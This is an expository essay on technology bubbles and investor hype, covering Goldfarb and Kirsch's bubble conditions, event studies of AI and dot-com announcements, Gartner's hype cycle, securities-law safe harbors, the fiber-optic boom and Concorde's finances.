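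In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with the original code and found that the collapse depends on the set date for adoption. When that date is near and the technology is just short of the hurdle, one more piece of good news can move adoption from "never" to "now", so the risk to the whole economy jumps. Real businesses can adopt a technology whenever they like. If the model allows this, the risk builds gradually and share prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi had also tested this version, but they reported the ratio of market value to book value, which falls even while prices rise because the firms' book value grows faster.

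Gutierrez and Ready also checked the dot-com crash. If the model were right, internet shares should have fallen while the companies' profitability was still improving, but profitability fell along with prices. For companies linked to AI, prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, when their data end. AI shares then dropped sharply in the autumn of 2026. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), attributes this to doubts about whether the leading AI companies will capture the profits, given growing competition from cheaper models. If he is right, bad news about profits, rather than the technology's success, caused this fall too.

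The reply doesn't refute the simpler point that, when growth is uncertain, it is reasonable to pay a high price for a company that could do very well or very badly. A later crash doesn't prove that the buyers were foolish. But the model is little reassurance about the money spent on building things, because the new economy in it is so small that experiments cost nothing, whereas a real boom can lose billions of dollars.

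### Four conditions for a bubble

A good story can make a very high price look reasonable. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the largest traditional toy seller. eToys had sales of $30 million in all of 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us took in a single day. Toys "R" Us earned $376 million that year. To justify its market value at the same ratio of value to earnings, eToys would have had to earn about $508 million a year, 17 times its sales. Its chief executive said it was losing money on purpose to grow, but it closed in March 2001.

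In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch, of the University of Maryland's business school, begin with eToys and study why some technologies attract this kind of speculation and others don't. Most books about bubbles examine only cases where one formed, so readers can't tell what causes a bubble from what is also present when there isn't one. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diets of winning racehorses without asking what the losers ate. So they started with a list of major innovations that other scholars had compiled for a different purpose, and looked for speculation in each.

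The book develops its theory from 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, then tests that theory, unchanged, on 30 more recent ones, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. Some descriptions of the book count only the first 58 technologies, while the publisher counts all 88. For each of the 58, the book draws on histories and newspapers of the time to establish how people expected to make money. No database of share prices goes back far enough, so the book sometimes uses price data compiled for the study, such as telephone share prices collected from old Boston newspapers.

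They conclude that four conditions make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty, mainly about who will profit and how. In the early 1920s radio plainly worked, but nobody knew whether the money would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters. Department stores ran stations at a loss to attract shoppers. Each theory appealed to different investors, who together pushed up share prices across the sector.

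The second condition is that the public can buy shares in pure plays, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on one technology. Without them, there is nothing to speculate in. The third is a story that aligns investors' beliefs, often helped by a dramatic event. It is easier to tell such a story about human flight than about polyester. The last condition is a supply of novice investors, who are more likely to buy when they have seen or used the product and so feel that they understand the business. One measure used to estimate the number of novices was how many months an average worker needed to earn the price of an average share.

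A demonstration may do little by itself to attract investment, as the history of the telephone shows. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his in August 1876. Nearly three years later, his company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Then Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, settled its legal dispute with Bell and agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Within months the last of the shares sold for $600. The telephone had not changed much in the meantime, but investors had learned that Bell's company would not have to fight a rich competitor for its profits.

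Electric lighting comes close to a controlled comparison, because investors in two cities invested in the same system. On April 29, 1879, Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps. Newspapers reported it with amazement, and people began to call electric light inevitable. Nobody knew how to charge for it, since there were no electricity meters. But the money came from a small circle of wealthy local businessmen who mostly kept their shares, and there was no bubble.

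In London the same system set off a rush to invest. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, and in mid-May the shares of the Anglo-American Brush company lost £600,000 of their value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference between London and New York to their stock exchanges. London listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. In New York buyers had to pay the next day. The cities differed in other ways too, including Britain's laws on lighting monopolies, but the technology was the same in both, so the lamps alone can't explain the boom.

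How well the four conditions work across the full sample is less clear. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from Goldfarb and Kirsch's university, claims that they help to separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance" but gives no figures. In the book, however, Goldfarb and Kirsch call the conditions neither necessary nor sufficient, and they end one chapter with technologies that should have produced bubbles according to the theory but did not.

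The argument is also partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and they call it a bubble if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story. Two of the four conditions are therefore part of the definition, so every bubble meets them. The fairer test is whether the conditions predict booms and busts, which depend on prices alone. Even in that test, Goldfarb and Kirsch had to judge how compelling a story was after they knew what had happened to the shares. The 30 later cases reduce this problem but don't remove it, since everyone already knew how the internet boom had ended.

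The four conditions don't indicate when a boom will end or how high prices will go first. When the book came out in February 2019, Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* asked Goldfarb whether any bubbles were forming. He named machine learning and said he thought Tesla was overvalued. Tesla's shares rose more than tenfold over the next two years, though he may have been right about the risk. The conditions are best read as warning signs whose accuracy nobody has properly measured.

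### Aviation shares after Lindbergh

On May 21, 1927, Charles Lindbergh landed in Paris after flying alone from New York for 33 and a half hours. The celebrated flight showed that a single-engined aircraft could cross the ocean with one man and a great deal of fuel, but not that anyone could make money by carrying passengers.

The flight was, however, useful commercial evidence for one company, Wright Aeronautical, which had made the engine. Other pilots would want an engine that could run for 33 hours over open water. Time magazine reported that Wright's shares "rose to spectacular heights on predictions of tremendous profits". Profits did rise at first, from $900,000 in 1927 to $2.4 million in 1928. Optimists hoped for $5 million in 1929, but the company earned $900,000 again, less than a fifth of what they had hoped for.

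Aviation met all four of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions. Nobody knew whether the money would come from mail, passengers, engines or airframes. Investors had plenty of pure plays to buy, since Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 share offerings by airlines and aircraft-related companies after the flight. Lindbergh supplied the story. In May 1928 Transcontinental Air Transport, a new company that planned to carry passengers across the United States by train and plane, announced that he would be its technical adviser. Aircraft shares in general jumped by up to 16 points on the news, according to the Manawatu Standard's *American Aviators* (1928), although Lindbergh had only agreed to advise one company. The novices were thousands of small speculators who all "suddenly became air-minded", according to Time.

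Lindbergh's flight explains at most part of the rise and fall in aviation shares. Nearly all American shares rose in these years and collapsed after October 1929. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, for example, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 for reasons unrelated to the flight, then fell to $15 in 1932. The general boom would have raised aviation shares to some extent without the flight, and the crash would have brought them down.

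Wright's accounts are more revealing than its share price because the stock market crash came only in the last weeks of October, too late to explain most of a fall of more than 60% in a full year's earnings. The money that followed Lindbergh's flight had also funded Wright's competitors, and a likelier cause is that the rush of new companies had produced more aircraft and engines than customers wanted, though the earnings figures alone can't confirm this. If so, investors' excitement damaged Wright's business.

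A bubble can leave something useful behind even when investors lose money. Quinn and Turner's *The Bubble Triangle* gives one argument in favor of bubbles, that they may fund technologies a fully efficient market would have left short of capital. Railways, cars and the internet all had bubbles, and all were worth having. The London lighting boom is a counterexample. After it collapsed, the gas companies encouraged Parliament to pass a restrictive law, and much of London stayed dark into the 1890s while Paris and New York had electric light.

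### Promises on stage and warnings in the filing

A company raising money often makes two very different statements about the same project, as SpaceX did when it promoted data centers in orbit and warned about them in its filing. American law encourages this, though it can look like bad faith.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. The lawyers who draft this description have a strong incentive to list too many risks, because the company can show that it warned investors if a listed risk comes true, but investors may sue if an unlisted one does.

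Congress gave promises legal protection in 1995, when it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Companies had complained that lawyers sued them whenever they missed a forecast and their share price fell. The act created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as projections of revenue and plans for future products. Investors who sue over such a statement lose if the company labeled it as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

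Either defense is enough. Several federal appeals courts have concluded that a forecast with good enough warnings is protected even if the executive who made it didn't believe it. An executive on a stage can say that the remarks are forward-looking and refer the audience to a written document for the warnings, which is why many product launches and earnings calls begin with a statement of this kind.

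The safe harbor applies only to lawsuits by investors, not to actions by the SEC. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so a private company raising money from venture capitalists can't use it. It also protects only statements about the future, such as "Our truck will be in production in two years." The claim "our truck works" is a statement of fact, and can be fraud if it is false.

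Faking a demonstration is legally much riskier than making an absurdly optimistic forecast about a real one. In 2018 the truck maker Nikola released a video of its prototype moving along a road, apparently under its own power, when the truck was in fact rolling downhill. A jury convicted the founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022 for misleading investors about the company's technology and business. President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

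The act also excludes any statement made in connection with an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Such a company has no history of public forecasts for investors to check. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it is also liable to buyers if the document that registers the shares contains a material false statement, even if the mistake was innocent.

Warnings still help in a first offering, under an older judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". A well-known 1993 case concerned bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus said the owners believed the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, and it did not. A federal appeals court threw out the bondholders' suit because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might fail. The warnings have to be specific to the project, and a general remark that all investments carry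 risk is not enough. Courts have also held that a company may be misleading investors if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

So SpaceX could not rely on the 1995 act to protect what it said in connection with its share sale, which made its specific warning about orbital data centers more valuable to the company. By its first earnings call in August, it was a reporting company, so its forecasts could qualify for the act's safe harbor.

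Because of this exclusion, American companies going public seldom print profit forecasts in the prospectus. In 2020 and 2021 many young technology firms, including Nikola, got around it by merging with shell companies that had already sold shares. They argued that a merger was not an initial public offering and published revenue projections for years ahead, sometimes before they had any sales. In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that denied the safe harbor to such deals.

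Companies' warnings to investors are hard to act on because they look much the same whether or not the company will succeed. Amazon told buyers of its shares in 1997 that it expected substantial losses for the foreseeable future, and Tesla gave a similar warning in 2010.

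## How share prices respond, and whether the hype cycle is real

Promises and warnings are a poor guide to which companies will succeed, but economists can measure how investors react to them. They usually use an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given the market's movement.

### How an event study works

In the simplest version, researchers use earlier data to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, and then calculate

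abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's beta and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. Suppose β is 1.5 and α is zero. On the day the company demonstrates a machine, the market rises 2% and the share rises 8%. The market accounts for 3%, so the abnormal return is 5%. That 5% could still be chance if the share often jumps for no obvious reason. Researchers prefer to average over many announcements, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. If random movement is typically 2% for one announcement, it is about 0.2% for the average of 100 independent ones.

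An abnormal return measures a change in investors' expectations, so a small reaction to a successful demonstration can mean that investors already expected it to succeed.

An event study can't show whether investors were right, because it measures prices over days or weeks, while profits take years to arrive. By then, too much else has happened to trace a company's results to one announcement. Following the share price for longer doesn't help much, because a later rise also shows only that investors' beliefs have changed.

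### A front-page story about old news

*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) studies a single share that soared on five-month-old information. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, was developing two drugs that shrank tumors in mice by cutting off the tumors' blood supply. When the journal *Nature* published the results in November 1997, the shares rose 28% to $15.25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. The *New York Times* covered the finding on an inside page. By Friday, May 1, 1998, the shares were back at about $12, roughly their price before the *Nature* article.

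That Sunday the *New York Times* put the drugs on its front page. On Monday EntreMed's shares reached $85 and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price. The company's finance chief told the Los Angeles Times that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings. In CNN Money's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998), the analyst Kurt Funderburg called the price "a bit overdone for something that hasn't even been tested in humans".

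The broad market barely moved that day, so Huberman and Regev hardly needed a formula to adjust for it. They found that other biotechnology shares jumped too, and that EntreMed stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. In November 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results. EntreMed's shares fell 24% in a day to about $25, which was still twice their price before the front-page story.

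The case is strong evidence that publicity can move a price without new facts, although the article did quote the Nobel laureate James Watson predicting a cure within two years, which was new (he later disputed the quotation). A single share also can't show how often this happens. EntreMed never brought either drug to market, but cutting off a tumor's blood supply did become a profitable treatment. US regulators approved Genentech's Avastin, which works this way, in 2004, and its sales reached billions of dollars a year. Investors who believed in the idea in 1998 were partly right, but they still lost money if they held EntreMed.

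### New names for old companies

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) used a larger sample and studied announcements with even less substance. It covered 95 companies that changed to internet-style names, usually by adding ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares earned an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and it did not fade in the months that followed.

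A new name can be an honest sign of a new strategy, and the companies chose to change their names when internet shares were already rising. But if investors had been responding to strategy, the companies with real internet businesses should have gained more than the others. The strategic explanation is even harder to believe given a 2005 follow-up by Cooper and other colleagues, which found that companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash earned abnormal returns of about 64% over the 60 days around the change.

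On April 15, 2026, the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become a provider of AI computing. Its shares rose 600% by the afternoon, although it had no history in the business (Wahba, 2026, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*). Shares in another small company, Myseum, rose nearly 150% after it added "AI" to its name (Invezz, 2026, *US firms pivot to AI as markets reward hype but punish missteps*). By June Allbirds had renamed itself Smartbird and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it still had no customers or data centers (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). Its share price had collapsed by September (Piancey, 2026, *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying*). Such cases show that a price rise can bring in money before a company has anything to sell, but journalists pick them because the jumps are spectacular, so they don't show how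 investors treat a typical AI announcement.

### Shares after AI announcements

Typical announcements have much smaller effects. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, by Keil, Martin and Schiereck, covers 526 AI announcements that large European companies made between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, or a loss of about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion. Investors reacted less negatively when the company named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists. The average may be negative because shareholders were sure of the cost but not of the benefit.

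Investors have responded better to patents. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, covers 30 years of AI innovation and finds that a company's value rises by $71 million on average after an AI patent, more than after any other type of patent. Companies with AI patents also grow faster than companies that patent other things. Growth is closer to evidence of business results than a share price alone, but companies able to invent in AI may have been likely to grow anyway.

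An announcement can also move the shares of companies that had nothing to do with it. In February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a former karaoke company with a market value of $6 million, announced that its software let customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. An index of American trucking shares fell 6.6% that day, and the freight broker CH Robinson fell 15%, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026). Investors had sold shares worth far more than Algorhythm on the strength of its own description of its product. A longer version of the article in SupplyChainBrain quotes Algorhythm's chief executive, who was surprised by the reaction.

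Investors lost the most after a claim about cost. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched the best American one on reasoning tests at less than a twentieth of the price. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The Stanford AI Index had estimated $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. If good models needed so little computing, developers might buy far fewer chips. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% between January 24 and 27. That figure is not adjusted for the wider market, but the Nasdaq 100 fell only 3% over the same days. Even if Nvidia usually moved twice as far as the index, the market's fall would account for only 6 of the 17 percentage points.

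As with EntreMed, the reaction came days after the information was public, though here outside analysts had added to it in the meantime. The fear about demand proved wrong, at least for the next year. In the year to April 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. But that revenue is Nvidia's customers' spending, so it doesn't show whether they will earn the money back.

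Taboga compares this with July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model close to the best in ability but not especially cheap. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but the largest losses in his July figures were at rival Chinese AI developers. Zhipu AI fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but earn their money from other businesses, fell about 1%. Investors seem to have distinguished between a threat to chip demand and a new competitor. Taboga warns against treating the falls as effects of the releases, since company earnings and, in July, news of the war between the United States and Iran also moved prices on those days.

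*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is closer to a standard event study. It measures AI use from 380 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service connecting users to hundreds of models, and identifies shares that tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. In the five days around releases by leading AI developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The exposed shares also did better by 0.34% a week in weeks without a major release, so much of the optimism built up gradually rather than in response to announcements.

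### Government bonds and AI releases

A rise in an AI company's shares may mean only that investors expect it to take profits from someone else. Andrews and Farboodi looked for a change of belief about the whole economy by studying US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Investors have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in future, or if they fear that AI might kill them. Either belief should push bond yields up, because investors should demand a higher return for lending to the government.

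Andrews and Farboodi (2025), by contrast, found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term yields fell around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

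Bond yields move for many reasons, so the study repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result as extreme as the real one would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was about 13%, too high to rule out luck. The study then split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general artificial intelligence earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected faster progress. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around random dates.

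The fall in yields suggests that investors treated model releases as news about the economy, but it doesn't show whether they thought the news was good. In a simple economic model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Other explanations allow for a better growth outlook. AI might enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

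The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Because the two papers have overlapping data but different results, they are weak evidence of what investors as a whole believe about AI.

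### Gartner's curve

Event studies cover days or weeks. The hype cycle is a claim about what happens over years: expectations of a technology rise steeply, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced it in 1995 in a report called *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. Gartner now draws the curve in five phases:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity. Often there is no usable product.
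2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The press reports early successes, and many companies try the technology and fail.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Interest fades, and some suppliers merge or close.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Companies learn where the technology is useful, and better versions appear.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption takes off.

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain that Gartner's analysts agree on a technology's position on the curve by discussing how much hype there is and how mature the technology is. Early on they rely mostly on the hype, and later mostly on performance and adoption. They also estimate how long the technology will take to reach the plateau, which normally takes five to eight years but can take two decades. There is no formula an outsider could use to check the result.

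Gartner says the chart helps clients decide when to adopt a technology. A company that can tolerate risk might move early, while a cautious one waits for others to prove the value. Linden and Fenn warn against investing in a technology just because it is fashionable, and against ignoring one just because it has disappointed people. This is good advice whether or not the curve is accurate. Gartner is also more cautious than many investors are after a demonstration, acknowledging that at the first phase "commercial viability is unproven".

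### What happens to technologies on the curve

Gartner's charts can't by themselves confirm the hype cycle, because the analysts who place technologies on the curve already assume that they follow it. *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) tested whether technologies moved along the curve from one year's chart to the next, using charts from 2003 to 2009, and found that many did not progress as the model predicts. It also criticized the curve for joining a wave of public excitement to a slower rise in maturity, two quantities with no common unit.

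Other researchers have measured excitement independently, for instance by counting news articles or internet searches. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed this work in *The Hype Cycle Model* and found that some technologies had a clear peak and trough but others did not, and that researchers disagreed about what to measure.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onward in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, over 50 appeared in only one year. He found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved through the phases roughly as expected. *The Economist* reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten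 of those that fall into the trough never come out.

A technology can disappear from a Gartner chart without having failed, since Gartner may rename it, merge it with another or move it to a more specialized chart. But the missing technologies point to the curve's main fault, the same selection bias that makes lists of mistaken experts misleading. Any technology in everyday use that once fell into the trough must have recovered, so recovery looks normal to people who study only technologies in everyday use. The curve always rises again after the trough. It leaves out technologies that never recover and those that succeed without ever causing much excitement.

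Linden and Fenn named these exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and trough. "Extinct" ones lose to a competitor before they mature, and "phoenix" ones go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies basically work but lack enough user interest or business justification to spread, which is almost the same as being technically but not economically feasible. With so many exceptions, hardly any outcome could contradict the model. The exceptions were also hard to identify at the time. The 2003 list of ghosts included video on demand, but Netflix began streaming films four years later.

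The first half of the hype cycle therefore has better support than the second. Excitement often runs ahead of results and then collapses, but recovery is far from certain. Even when a technology recovers, its early investors may not get their money back. After the dot-com crash, the internet kept growing and Amazon eventually became one of the world's most valuable companies, but eToys had closed.

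### Whether bubbles pay for useful things

Some economists think these losses are worthwhile for society. Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that each major technology since the Industrial Revolution has had two periods. In the first, speculators pour money into the new technology and build its infrastructure, and this period usually ends in a crash. In the second, businesses and households put the infrastructure to wide use. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, similarly argued in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that careful investors won't pay for networks whose uses nobody can yet predict, so less careful investors have to. He distinguishes bubbles in shares, which mainly hurt shareholders, from bubbles that banks finance with loans, which can damage the whole economy.

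Britain's railway boom of the 1840s fits this account fairly well. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Over the same years the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, mostly at shareholders' expense, and people used the lines for generations. But Belgium's government planned and built a main network from 1834, so a country could get railways without a mania. Competition also made the British network wasteful. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), Mark Casson used hindsight to design an alternative that could have provided similar service with about 13,000 miles of track instead of the 20,000 that existed by 1914.

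The optical fiber boom of the late 1990s is a better test, because investors had a specific forecast that outsiders could check. Telecommunications executives repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, but in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it had since slowed to doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold.

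Companies laid cable for the larger figure. In 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* cited an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 2.7% of the fiber was in use. That exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is most of the cost, so it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. But the financial losses were real. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million.

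Bankruptcy made the fiber cheap to use. The airship company from earlier earned $12 million a year above its running costs, far too little to repay $200 million with an 8% return. A new owner who bought the fleet for $50 million at the start of its ten years would need only about $7.5 million a year for the same return, and would have a good business. Similarly, the new owners of the fiber could charge prices that would have ruined the companies that laid it. Internet firms and their customers got cheap long-distance capacity, and the original shareholders and lenders paid for most of it.

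Companies would probably have built much of this network later anyway. If traffic doubled every year and 2.7% of the fiber was enough in 2002, traffic would have filled the network in about five years, and in practice it would have taken longer because new equipment let each strand carry more. Companies that followed actual demand could have postponed much of the digging, although capacity would have cost more in the meantime. The boom also did little to improve the connections between the long-distance network and people's homes, many of which were still slow telephone lines.

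Fiber laid before customers needed it could still be used when they did, because it lasts for decades. Much of the money in the current AI build-out is going into chips, which become outdated within years.

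## Concorde, Iridium and Starlink: working systems and who recovered the money

Like the fiber networks, Concorde and Iridium went on working after the people who paid for them had lost their money. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Iridium, a satellite telephone network that opened in 1998, still carries calls. SpaceX's Starlink network, by contrast, makes a large profit. The engineering succeeded in all three, so the different financial results must have other causes.

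### Concorde's options and orders

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to develop an airliner that would cruise at twice the speed of sound. Hansard (1974), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the government's successive estimates of what development would cost the two countries:

| Date of estimate | In money of the day | In 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
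| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

After adjusting for inflation, Concorde's cost had risen to about three and a half times the first estimate. Development continued for several more years, but in 1985 the government told Parliament that it had no final total adjusted for inflation. By then, Britain alone had spent £795 million on development and net production costs, before adjusting for inflation, against an original estimate of £75 million to £85 million for its share (Hansard, 1985).

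Many airlines reserved places on Concorde's production line by taking options, though they doubted that a supersonic airliner would make money, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The list in *Concorde orders and options*, on the enthusiasts' site Heritage Concorde, adds up to 74 aircraft for 16 airlines by the end of April 1967, almost two years before the first flight. Nearly all of these were options rather than firm orders.

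On July 28, 1972, BOAC, which later became part of British Airways, ordered five Concordes and Air France ordered four. Once they had ordered, the other airlines had a limited time to decide whether to use their options, as the minister Michael Heseltine explained in Hansard. United gave up its options that November. Pan Am cancelled on January 31, 1973, and TWA followed within minutes. By mid-February, ten airlines held the remaining 33 options (Hansard, 1973), most of which lapsed later that year.

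Withdrawing from Concorde cost Pan Am and TWA very little, because the manufacturers had to return their deposits of £389,399 and 5.4 million French francs (Hansard, 1973). At the exchange rates of the time, the deposits came to about $2 million for 14 aircraft, or a third of one percent of the total price at the $46 million the manufacturers were asking for each.

By then, Concorde had been flying at twice the speed of sound for more than two years. The test flights had gone well, but no Western airline had taken a new option since 1967. According to Heritage Concorde, the manufacturers needed at least 150 sales to break even, so they would have fallen far short of that even if every option had become an order. They built 20 aircraft, and 14 entered airline service, seven with each national carrier.

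### Why the other airlines left

Concorde needed a lot of fuel because, at twice the speed of sound, a wing produces less than half as much lift for each unit of drag as an ordinary airliner's does, and the engines have to produce much more thrust to keep the aircraft up. Pan Am calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It was also five to six times as expensive to buy per seat. A 747 cost about $25 million and carried 375 people, while Concorde carried at most 128. Pan Am thought it might have to charge 20% more than the first-class fare, and doubted that many people would pay that to save three hours.

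Middle East Airlines, which held two options on Concorde, disagreed. It thought it could make a profit on flights between Beirut and New York with 52% of the seats filled. Its general manager reasoned that travelers already paid 40% extra for a wider seat and a free drink. But he wanted other airlines to fly Concorde first, and a way out of the contract if American airports refused to admit the plane.

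Heavy fuel consumption also limited Concorde's range. About half of its takeoff weight was fuel, yet it could fly only about 4,000 miles, enough to cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific. Qantas feared that a full aircraft could not manage the 3,939 miles from Sydney to Singapore, and a refueling stop would use up much of the time passengers were paying to save.

Noise made more routes unsuitable for Concorde. People all along the path of a supersonic aircraft hear its shock wave as a loud bang. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, so Concorde had no advantage on routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Its engines were also very loud at takeoff, and New York granted landing rights only after a long dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST*.

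Concorde suited so few routes that airlines needed few aircraft, which raised the fixed cost per aircraft. The 1973 estimate of development costs comes to about £7 million per aircraft if divided among 150, but £76 million, roughly four times the asking price, if divided among the 14 that entered service.

Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy Concorde more than eight months before the oil crisis began in October 1973. The crisis, which people often blame for Concorde's failure, did make the aircraft more expensive to fly, but it did not cause those cancellations.

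### British Airways' operating profit

From the 1980s, British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde, as the aircraft's defenders point out. Fares more than covered fuel, crews and maintenance, but taxpayers had already absorbed the capital cost. The airline got one of its aircraft for £1 after Iran cancelled its order. In the early years, Concorde did not earn enough to cover the dividend that British Airways owed the state on the capital used to buy the fleet. Ministers put the lost dividends at around £20 million by March 1978, according to Hansard, and the government later wrote off the capital. The state also spent £81.7 million between 1980 and 1984 on technical support for aircraft in service and some remaining development work, before the airline took over the support costs.

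Under the loan formula from the airship example, Concorde would have had to earn about £75 million a year above its running costs to repay Britain's £795 million over 25 years with an 8% return. That is more than £10 million a year for each of British Airways' seven aircraft, and it ignores the interest that built up before passenger service began. British Airways was still right to keep flying Concorde, for the same reason that the airship company was right to keep flying.

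In a 1977 cost-benefit study, the economist David Henderson, who had worked in the ministry responsible for the project, estimated that Concorde and a British nuclear reactor program had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices (Kelsey, 2023, *When Missions Fail*). Henderson called them "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". His verdict leaves out other possible benefits to Britain, such as experience of building aircraft with European partners, though these would have to be very large to offset the losses.

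### Boom Supersonic's orders and turbines

Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, is trying to bring back supersonic travel with Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers. In January 2025 its small demonstrator, XB-1, flew faster than sound. The flight showed that Boom could design and build a supersonic aircraft. But XB-1 used existing military engines, so the flight didn't test the new engine that Overture needs or show what a seat would cost.

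Boom Supersonic counts 130 aircraft in its order book, "including orders and pre-orders". United has agreed to buy 15 if they meet its requirements and has options on 35 more, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). American Airlines has a similar mix of agreed purchases and options, but it paid a non-refundable deposit on its first 20 aircraft, a firmer commitment than any Pan Am made to Concorde. Like Concorde's options, most of these commitments show early interest rather than a decision to buy at a known price and running cost.

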